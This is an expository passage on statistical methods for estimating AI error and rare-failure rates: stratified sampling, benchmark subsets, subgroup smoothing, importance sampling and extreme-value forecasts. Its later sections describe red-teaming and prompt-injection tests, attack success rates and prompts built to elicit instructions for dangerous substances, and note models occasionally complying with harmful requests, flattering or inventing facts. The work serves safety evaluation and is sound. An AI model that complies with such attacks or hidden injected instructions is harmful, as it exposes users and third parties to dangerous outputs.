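In the worst case, the judge scored the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly supported by their cited evidence, but people found support for only 77% of them. The formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. In the best case, the five lowest strata really had no variation, so moving labels elsewhere did no harm. When Liu and colleagues made the scores more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests, which suggests that overconfident scores are the main danger.

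Another method learned the allocation from a pilot that used about a fifth of the labels. For 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, averaging the learned allocation with the score-based one gave a lower error than the score-based one alone. But the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. One reason is that the final estimate reused the pilot results, which had already helped decide how many labels each stratum would get.

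Allocating samples by stratum variance may reduce error only a little, even when the variances are known exactly. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of its value under uniform sampling, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%. Neyman allocation with the true variances would have reduced it to 82.8%.

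Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten strata based on scores, proportional allocation and a weighted average of the human labels, which seems right for most testers. The main exception is a rare failure concentrated in a small, known part of the traffic. Neyman allocation helps much more there, provided that testers still sample enough cases from the rest of the traffic to reveal unexpected failures.

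### Chosen and random benchmark subsets

Running a large benchmark can be expensive, so researchers have proposed replacing it with a small subset of its questions. A typical method takes earlier models' results on every question, groups questions with similar results and keeps one from each group. The aim is to predict a new model's score on the full benchmark from a few dozen questions.

Random subsets of a benchmark can estimate the full score nearly as well as subsets chosen by the best existing selection methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores on random subsets differed from the full score by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.2 points for the best existing selection method and 21 for one version of the worst. In *Putting HUMANS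 first* (2026), a study of audio models, scores on random subsets of 200 items correlated at 0.959 with scores on the full benchmark, and random subsets did better than several selection methods.

Choosing a subset's questions, rather than sampling them at random, helps most when the subset is tiny. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, ten well-chosen questions were enough to correctly rank models more than 4 points apart at least 80% of the time. No method using ten questions could do this for models 3.5 points apart. Ranking similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the selection methods.

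Selection methods also rely on new models struggling with the same questions as old ones. Kawano and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which no selection method consistently beat a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the models used to build the method. Developers usually want to test a model like that. A chosen subset is also not a probability sample, so the tester can't calculate an ordinary confidence interval.

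Random subsets occasionally give estimates that are far off. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so an easy subset makes all of them look good. Suppose a tester draws 100 of 1,000 questions, each model answers about half correctly, and the results of any two models have a correlation of 0.3. In roughly one draw in 20, the average score across a large group of models will be off by at least 5 points. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error, because the models share it.

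To avoid bad draws, Ling and colleagues generate many random subsets and run a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions. They keep the subset on which these models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. This reduced the average estimation error on text benchmarks from 3.5 to 2.9 points. Like stratification, the method keeps the random draw but rules out unbalanced samples.

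### Subgroups with few labels

A subgroup can have a much higher error rate than the overall rate, so developers also want separate rates for each language, task type or group of users. A sample of 2,000 cases spread evenly over 40 subgroups has 50 in each. If the error rate in one of them is 5%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points.

Government statisticians have the same difficulty when a national survey reaches only a few people in each county. A standard solution is the *Fay-Herriot model*, which combines each subgroup's own result with a prediction based on all the subgroups. If zᵢ is the direct estimate for subgroup i, dᵢ is its variance and mᵢ is the prediction from a regression on known features of the subgroups, the smoothed estimate is

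γᵢzᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)mᵢ, where γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + dᵢ).

Here σ² measures how much the true rates differ from the regression's predictions. Suppose σ is 3 percentage points, the regression predicts an error rate of 10% for some language, and the tester finds 6 errors in 30 cases, or 20%. The direct estimate has a standard error of 7.3 points, so γ is 0.14 and the smoothed estimate is 11.4%. With 200 errors in 1,000 cases, γ would be 0.85 and the smoothed estimate 18.5%.

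Kawano and colleagues improved the direct estimates with tuned prediction-powered inference before smoothing them. They tested this on two datasets in which every outcome was known, drawing 10% of the cases to label and repeating the draw 100 times. One dataset was a benchmark of 9,324 questions in 34 task types, answered by Microsoft's phi-4, with about 27 labels for each type. The prediction for each question was the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly.

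The other was the PRISM dataset, which they treated as the traffic of a service that sends conversations to 21 different models. Its 68,371 responses fell into 63 subgroups, one for each combination of model and conversation type, with about 108 labels each. The outcome was the user's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 100. The predictions came from a language-model judge and from features of the conversation, such as the length of the response. The table shows the typical error of a subgroup estimate:

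| | Benchmark (percentage points) | Traffic (rating points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate from labels | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| With tuned predictions | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| With predictions and smoothing | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| With smoothing by category as well | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The best method improved precision as much as collecting almost twice as many labels on the benchmark and about 2.7 times as many on the traffic data. In the quarter of traffic subgroups with the least precise direct estimates, the average 95% interval shrank from 15 rating points to 7. Those subgroups also had the lowest satisfaction, so the extra precision came where a developer would need it most. On the benchmark, every method's intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

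Most of the gain came from the information about the subgroups. On the benchmark, smoothing towards a common average without any predictions barely helped. The best version differed between datasets. Grouping related subgroups into categories helped on the benchmark but hurt on the traffic data once the model included the conversation features. Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a form of cross-validation that estimates each method's error from the labelled sample alone. In their worked example from the traffic data, it ranked seven candidate methods in the correct order.

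These outcomes were not rare, and the method could work poorly for failure rates well below 1%. If a subgroup has no failures in its sample, the usual formula gives dᵢ = 0. The model then treats the estimate of zero as exact and doesn't smooth it. A tester could avoid this by calculating dᵢ from the failure rate of all subgroups combined, but the model's normal approximation would still be poor.

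### Subgroup analysis in trials

Medical researchers are wary of subgroup results. In ISIS-2, a large heart attack trial published in 1988, aspirin clearly reduced deaths. To show how misleading subgroup results can be, the researchers split the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra. Trial designers now usually name a few subgroups in advance and test whether the treatment's effect differs between them, instead of testing it in each one separately.

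Such tests need large samples. If a trial splits its patients into two equal subgroups, the difference between the effects in the two subgroups has four times the variance of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients.

The warning about searching through many subgroups also applies to AI testing. Suppose a developer tests 20 languages with 100 cases each, and the true error rate is 5% in all of them. The worst language will typically show an error rate of about 9%, and the best 1% or 2%. If the developer retests only the worst language, its error rate will often fall even though the model hasn't changed. Smoothing reduces this problem by pulling extreme results towards the prediction.

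But the usual assumption in trials, that subgroups are alike until proven otherwise, is a poor one for error rates. A drug's relative effect is often similar in different patients, whereas error rates can differ between subgroups by a factor of 40, as in the opening example. A developer should therefore plan from the start to report rates for important subgroups instead of treating them as exploratory.

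### Strata for precision and quotas for fairness

To estimate the overall error rate precisely, a tester should form strata that separate likely failures from likely successes, regardless of who the users are. Checking whether the system works for everyone instead requires enough cases from each group of users, including groups that account for little of the traffic.

Suppose three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of traffic and the error rate is 5% in each. With 2,000 cases, proportional allocation gives the least common language 20 cases, with a 36% chance that none contains an error. Neyman allocation gives the same result because the three error rates are equal. Under either method, 20 cases are too few to tell whether the system fails speakers of that language more often.

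With a quota of 200 cases for each of the two smaller languages, evaluators could estimate each language's error rate to within about 3 percentage points. This would raise the standard error of the overall rate only from 0.49 to 0.51 percentage points, whereas dividing the cases equally among the three languages would raise it to 0.76. A modest minimum for each group therefore adds little to the overall standard error, and equal quotas make sense mainly when comparing the groups matters more than estimating the overall rate.

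The tester still has to fill each quota at random from that group's traffic. Otherwise it becomes a convenience sample of the right size.

Smoothing can work against the purpose of a quota. If the system fails speakers of one language twice as often as the statistical model predicts, smoothing will pull the estimated error rate down towards the prediction, most strongly when that language has few cases. A developer who reports smoothed rates should also publish the direct estimates and their intervals, so that readers can see how much of the apparent equality between groups comes from the model.

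## Estimating rare failures

Quotas and smoothing help only if the sample contains some failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a sample of 2,000 cases has a 98% chance of containing none.

By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 random cases with no failures. At one minute per answer, grading them would take one person two and a half years of full-time work. A model that fails at that rate would still produce about 1,000 failures in 100 million uses.

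Like the failure-free test for the billing chatbot, this one rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 200,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance, a model would have to fail less than about once in 1.3 million uses.

### What failure-free testing can show

Engineers who build flight-control software have had to estimate rare failures for decades. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that such a strict figure isn't unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

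In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system whose chance of failing in a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

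Extrapolating from earlier progress doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the changed program seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining a language model can change its answers to any prompt, so a developer who retrains after finding a failure can't simply add new test cases to the earlier count.

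Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the chance of a further t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The next failure-free period therefore has an even chance of being at least as long as the one already observed. The same formula applies to uses instead of hours. After 300,000 conversations without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next 300,000 is 50%, and the chance of none in the next 100 million is 0.3%.

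A tester who already has good reason to trust the system can conclude more, but nearly all of the final confidence then comes from the earlier belief. For example, a tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure beforehand. A developer's record is weak support for such a belief. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the tester had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the next system will be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8% chance of falling short. The engineering standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate statistically, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

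Language models are easier to test than flight computers in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so generating 300,000 answers is feasible. It is harder to find 300,000 cases that represent real use and to grade the answers correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also require software tests to represent real use.

### Side effects that trials miss

Drug regulators don't ask companies to prove before approval that serious side effects are extremely rare. For drugs intended for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, they expect companies to give the drug to about 1,500 people in total, including those who take it only briefly. This figure comes from the ICH guideline E1, published in the United States as FDA's *Guideline on the Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) and also published by the European and Japanese regulators,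 EMA and PMDA.

Under the guideline, 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to study side effects that occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. The guideline also calls for 100 patients who take the drug for at least a year, because some side effects appear or worsen only after long use. If none of the 100 has a serious side effect, the guideline accepts this as reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is no higher than 3%. This bound follows from the rule of three.

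With 1,500 patients and no events, the upper bound is 0.2%. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not appearing in the trials, but if a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have it. Regulators therefore rely on monitoring after approval, in which doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, although many cases go unreported.

An AI developer can monitor harm more effectively than a drug maker can. Harmful answers are recorded in the log, and there is usually no doubt that the model produced them. The developer can also draw a random sample of uses instead of waiting for reports. A popular chatbot receives 100 million prompts far sooner than a new drug reaches a million patients, so both evidence and harm accumulate quickly.

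A staged release limits the harm. Suppose a developer sends a million conversations a day to the new model and it fails in one of every 100,000, or ten a day. The grader from the earlier example of mostly false flags would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 1,000 good answers. People could check the flagged answers daily and withdraw the model if they found too many real failures. For a failure that could kill someone, ten a day may be too many even during a trial release, so developers also want an estimate before anyone uses the model.

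### Rare answers and rare prompts

The failure rate is the sum, over all prompts x, of P(x) × q(x), where P(x) is the share of real use that consists of prompt x and q(x) is the chance that the model's answer to it fails. A rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise if the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on every prompt, or if it always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest. Repeated answers to the same few prompts can reveal the first kind of failure but not the second.

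Models that refuse a harmful request nearly every time may still comply occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

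Mistakes by the grader could explain part of this increase. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would have at least one false flag among 10,000 answers. The grader must have had a lower error rate on Olmo's answers, because only 17.9% of requests were flagged, but it could have made more mistakes on Llama's.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare failure rate by drawing cases from a distribution Q in which failures are common. The tester then weights each failure by its true probability divided by its probability under Q:

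estimated rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Pinterest's risk-based sample uses the same kind of weighting. The estimate is unbiased if every case that can fail has some chance of selection under Q.

Suppose prompts about combining two particular medicines make up 1 in 10,000 real prompts, and the model fails on 10% of these prompts and on no other prompts. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. A tester draws 1,000 prompts, half about the medicines and half from all other traffic. Each prompt about the medicines gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The 500 prompts about the medicines will produce about 50 failures, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000. Simple random sampling would need about 5 million prompts for the same precision.

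Suppose the model also fails on 40% of prompts about another topic that nobody has thought to test, which also makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts. The true failure rate is then 5 per 100,000. There is a 98% chance that the 500 prompts from other traffic contain no failure on the second topic. In that case the tester still reports about 1 per 100,000, with the same narrow interval, and understates the true rate by a factor of five. The interval doesn't reflect this error because the tester calculates it only from the failures found.

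In the remaining 2% of tests, at least one of the 500 prompts reveals the second problem. That failure has a weight of about 2, 10,000 times the weight of the others, and it raises the estimate to about 200 per 100,000. The average over many repetitions is exactly right, but almost every estimate is far too low or far too high.

### Estimating rare answers to a given prompt

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate q(x), the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They choose the strength of the change by running a pilot on about a tenth of the prompts and picking the version that should give the least variable estimates. They then sample answers from the altered model and use a grader to identify the harmful ones. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model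 divided by its probability under the altered one.

Altering the model more strongly produces more harmful answers, but the original model may almost never write those answers, so the importance weights vary widely. Blending the altered model with the original reduces this problem. The method assumes that the altered model produces the kinds of harmful answer that account for most of the original model's risk.

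The researchers compared estimates from 1,000 altered answers per prompt with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. The estimates generally agreed with the counts, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while direct counting would find no failures in that many answers 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested on 20 prompts each.

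These comparisons can't confirm the lowest estimates. If a direct count of 10,000 answers includes one failure, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000. The researchers also left out prompts for which the direct count was zero. They report a 5 in a trillion chance that one model would answer a certain request harmfully. No feasible direct count could check this estimate, which would be too low if the researchers missed a kind of harmful answer.

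Rewording a request can change the probability of failure. For one request, the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate across all users who ask the same thing.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses extrapolation for the same kind of problem. The method requires two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training that makes a failure rarer. It also requires the probability that each version assigns to every possible next token (the word fragments a model writes in) and a fixed rule for labelling failures. In the main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret strings without the time taken revealing anything about them. It fails if it writes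 an ordinary comparison.

The method has three steps:

1. *Amplify.* The training changed the probability of each token. The researchers reverse that change by an adjustable amount α. At α = −1 the model is the safer version, at 0 it is the earlier version, and above 0 it fails more often than either.
2. *Locate.* They generate answers at several values of α and measure how far the model's behaviour has moved from the earlier version. This takes no labels and helps them choose a value, α*, at which failures should be common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a roughly straight line.
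3. *Estimate.* They label 1,024 answers at α* and calculate the failure rate there, P*. For each failed answer, they also calculate how quickly its log-probability changes with α. The average over the failures estimates s, the slope of the line.

The estimated failure rate at any lower value β is then

P* × exp(s(β − α*)).

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rate for the safer version, which is 5.5 units lower, would be 12.1% × exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 100,000. A slope 10% lower would make the estimate 2.5 times as high, so the result depends heavily on the line being straight.

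Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code. The researchers included only rates for which the direct count found at least five failures.

They also applied importance sampling to the same labelled answers, and one result closely resembles the invented medicines example. For one programming task, the direct count found 21 failures, a rate of 12 per 100,000. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of that rate, and the 95% interval for this ratio had an upper limit of 2%. None of the failing programs in the direct count were among the amplified model's failures. For another task, the importance-sampling estimate was too high by a factor of 11. Extrapolation was much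 closer in both cases, but elsewhere one of its estimates was too low by a factor of eight and another was too high by a factor of five.

When failures take a single form, importance sampling can be better than extrapolation. On short expressions, a version that used a labelled pilot to choose α typically missed the direct count by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, though it needed about four times as many labels. A large gap between the two estimates from the same answers is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because both come from the same failures.

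### Estimating the share of failing prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a version of this problem in which a given prompt always produces the same answer, and the prompts that produce the answer of interest are rare. Wu and Hilton studied very small models that always choose the most likely next token, and generated inputs by drawing each token independently from a specified distribution. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would come next, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against results from 4.3 billion random inputs.

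Importance sampling did best, but it requires finding inputs that produce the token, and if the search fails, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail, which was less accurate but still better than random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this approach by moving samples of internal activity towards the rare output in stages. Its estimates can be no more accurate than the fitted distribution it samples from.

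*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often larger models fail on school maths problems. It uses nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions, all equally likely. The failures were concentrated in a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7.

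The *cross-entropy method* learns such patterns automatically. The tester draws problems at random, keeps those the model gets wrong, and calculates each value's share of the failures, weighting each failure by P/Q. The tester then raises the sampling probability of values common among failures and repeats the process. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds, each time moving the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the shares calculated in that round. If 2/7 were one of 20 equally likely values and accounted for 82% of failures, its sampling probability would rise from 5% to about 13% after one round and 55% after ten.

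The method then mixes in 10% to 50% ordinary random sampling to prevent extreme weights, and applies the importance-sampling formula. It adjusts each blank separately, so it may not work well if failures depend on particular combinations of values. It also saves little if failures are spread evenly.

The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many problems for an equally narrow interval. In that case, the model answered each problem 16 times and its most common answer was taken as final. The factor fell to 2.8 with eight answers and 1.1 with four. Users usually see one answer, so the larger savings apply to a different error rate from the one they experience.

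The researchers checked interval coverage by repeating each estimate 100 times. They reported savings only for settings in which 98 to 100 of the 99% intervals contained the reference rate. A tester who doesn't know the true rate couldn't select settings this way. The estimated rates were also well above the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" implies. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. The method can clearly distinguish models that look equally perfect on an ordinary benchmark, but its value at much lower rates hasn't been tested.

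### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for both kinds of rarity. They estimate q(x), which they call the *elicitation probability*, for each prompt in a small sample, and use the highest values to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

The tester converts each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that the points will lie roughly on a straight line for many common distributions. The tester fits this line and extends it to rarer prompts.

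Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln q by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a failure probability of at least 1 in a million, and the worst prompt fails with probability 1 in 10,000. Going from the worst of 100 prompts to the worst of 1,000 then changes the exponent from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor again gives a forecast of 10 to the power −2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could learn from this that some users will probably get harmful answers fairly often, even though no answer in the test was harmful.

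Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that a language model had written to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

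A smaller and more realistic test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on prompts from different distributions, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecast is also sensitive to which prompts are sampled, because it uses only the ten highest values. If the worst prompts come from one unusual topic and the sample has none from it, the problem can't be detected from the line.

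Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates for individual prompts. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both parts. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### Getting a rate for real traffic

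None of the four published tests used a random sample of real prompts, so none of their results is a failure rate in deployment. The table shows what each method would need to produce one:

| | What is rare | Access needed | What a real-traffic rate would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | The model's internal workings | An average over random real prompts |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers | Token probabilities from two versions | An average over random real prompts |
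| Kim and colleagues | Prompts | Ability to run the model | Real frequencies instead of equal ones |
| Jones and colleagues | Both | Token probabilities or many answers per prompt | Test prompts drawn at random from real use |

Averaging over real prompts works well if many prompts each have a small chance of producing a failure. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 prompts from a log and estimates the failure probability of each by importance sampling. If every prompt has a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, the average will be a good estimate of the overall rate. But if one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the others almost never do, there is a 98% chance that the sample will contain no prompt that always fails. The estimate will then be close to zero, no matter how many answers the developer generates.

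To find rare prompts, the developer needs a large log and a way to guess which prompts are risky. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a log of a million conversations would contain only about ten failures. If sampling by a risk score like Pinterest's made failures ten times as common in the sample, the developer would have to grade about 100,000 conversations instead of a million to find ten failures. Ten failures would give a margin of error of at least 60% of the rate, and more if the weights varied much. Replaying logged conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, has a detection limit for the same reason.

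A developer who uses importance sampling should also grade a simple random sample and publish both results. If 30,000 random cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below 10 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, even if the developer's search for failures missed some kinds. Importance sampling might give an estimate of 1 per 100,000 for the same model. That estimate may well be closer to the true rate, but it relies on the search having found every important kind of failure.

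## What red-team samples can estimate

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. Like importance sampling, it concentrates on cases that are likely to fail. Importance sampling works because the tester knows each case's chance of selection, but nobody can calculate that chance for cases a red team chooses. The usual statistic in red-teaming is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of goals pursued, that produce the targeted failure.

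Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to work, adapt each prompt to earlier answers, and often stop once they succeed. Any of these habits can change the measured success rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A tester who stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts will report 4.7% on average, because lucky early successes produce very high rates. Pooling the successes and attempts of many testers removes this bias, but only if the chance stays at 1%, and testers who learn from each answer are trying to raise it.

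OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the choice of prompts affects what a test can estimate. In one test, OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had written to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models, and reported the share that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. The earlier models did worse, as OpenAI expected. A new model that was just as vulnerable would probably also do better than the old one on these prompts, because not every prompt that beat the old model would beat the new one. The intervals apply at most to further prompts from the same attackers, because the prompts weren't sampled from deployment. OpenAI warns that the older models' results don't represent real traffic.

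### Goals, testers and attempts

An attack success rate can be a proper estimate once the tester defines a population. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. A goal is something harmful that the attacker wants from the model, and an attacker may try many prompts to reach it. To define the estimand, testers have to specify what counts as success, which goals they mean, and what resources and information the attacker has. With n goals and up to K attempts at each, the usual rate is

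(number of goals reached at least once in K attempts) / n.

The unit of replication depends on the claim:

| What the tester wants to know | Population | Unit of replication |
|---|---|---|
| The share of harmful goals that an attacker reaches in K attempts | The goals that the list represents | Goal |
| The share of testers who can break the model in a day | The pool from which the testers came | Tester |
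| How often a fixed automated attacker succeeds at one goal | All possible runs of that attacker | Attempt |

Most lists of harmful goals are convenience samples. As with benchmark accuracy, repeated runs are enough to measure an attacker's success rate on a fixed list of, say, 50 goals. But estimating the success rate on similar goals means treating the 50 as a sample. A success rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, however many times the attacker tries each goal.

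Suppose a company randomly draws 20 testers from 500 who have signed up, gives each a day, and three succeed. The estimated share of the pool who would succeed in a day is 15%, with a Wilson interval of 5% to 36%. If the 20 testers sent 2,000 prompts in total, applying the same formula to 3 successes in 2,000 would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.05% to 0.44%, because the prompts are not independent and were not sampled from any population.

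*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is based on the last answer. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared memory. An automated attacker's attempts are therefore separate trials only if it learns nothing from one to the next. If it does learn, each complete run is one trial.

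The unit isn't always clear in published figures. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so the rate per response is unknown.

### One attempt or a hundred

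If an attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table applies this to the two models from the earlier example, which a test with one run per prompt can't tell apart:

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
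| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

An attacker who keeps trying will get almost any output they want from the model in the middle column. The other model's developer could remove the problem by fixing a few prompts.

Real models fall in between. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, covers tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. In a test with a graphical interface and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If every case had a 17.8% chance on each attempt, the rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. About a fifth of the cases must therefore have been much harder to break than the average suggests.

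Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both kinds of rate for a test on coding tasks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. These are the results with the models' reasoning switched on and without the detectors that Anthropic adds to its products:

| | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
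| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 |

Per attempt, Fable 5.1 was 3.5 times as vulnerable as Opus 5, but the attacker broke only four more scenarios against it. The per-attempt rate matters more when attackers get a single chance, and the number of scenarios broken matters more when they can keep trying.

The 8,000 attempts also contain less information than 8,000 independent attempts would. If they were independent, the margin of error on Fable 5.1's 9.26% rate would be 0.6 points. If outcomes in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be about 61 and the margin for similar scenarios would be about 5 points. Even that margin would understate the uncertainty for new scenarios, because the attacker had trained on these 40 scenarios. The small rates are also noisy. With reasoning off, the number of scenarios in which Sonnet 5 was broken rose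 from four to seven when the detectors were added. Those figures come from about 12 and 16 successful attempts, so chance is a likelier explanation than harm from the detectors.

*Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, suggests estimating how the chance that an attempt succeeds varies across prompts, instead of publishing the success rate for a single number of attempts. If attempts are independent, that distribution determines the success rate for any number of attempts. A developer who can't estimate the distribution can at least report the rate for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic does in another test for 1, 10 and 15.

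### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are accurate enough to reflect those quantities. They liken a violation of the first condition to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for the treated patients and three-year survival for the controls, a mismatch that no statistical test could correct.

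A well-known paper reported that its own attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%. These rates are not directly comparable because the new method had 392 chances at each goal, while the older one had a single final response. With 392 independent chances, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

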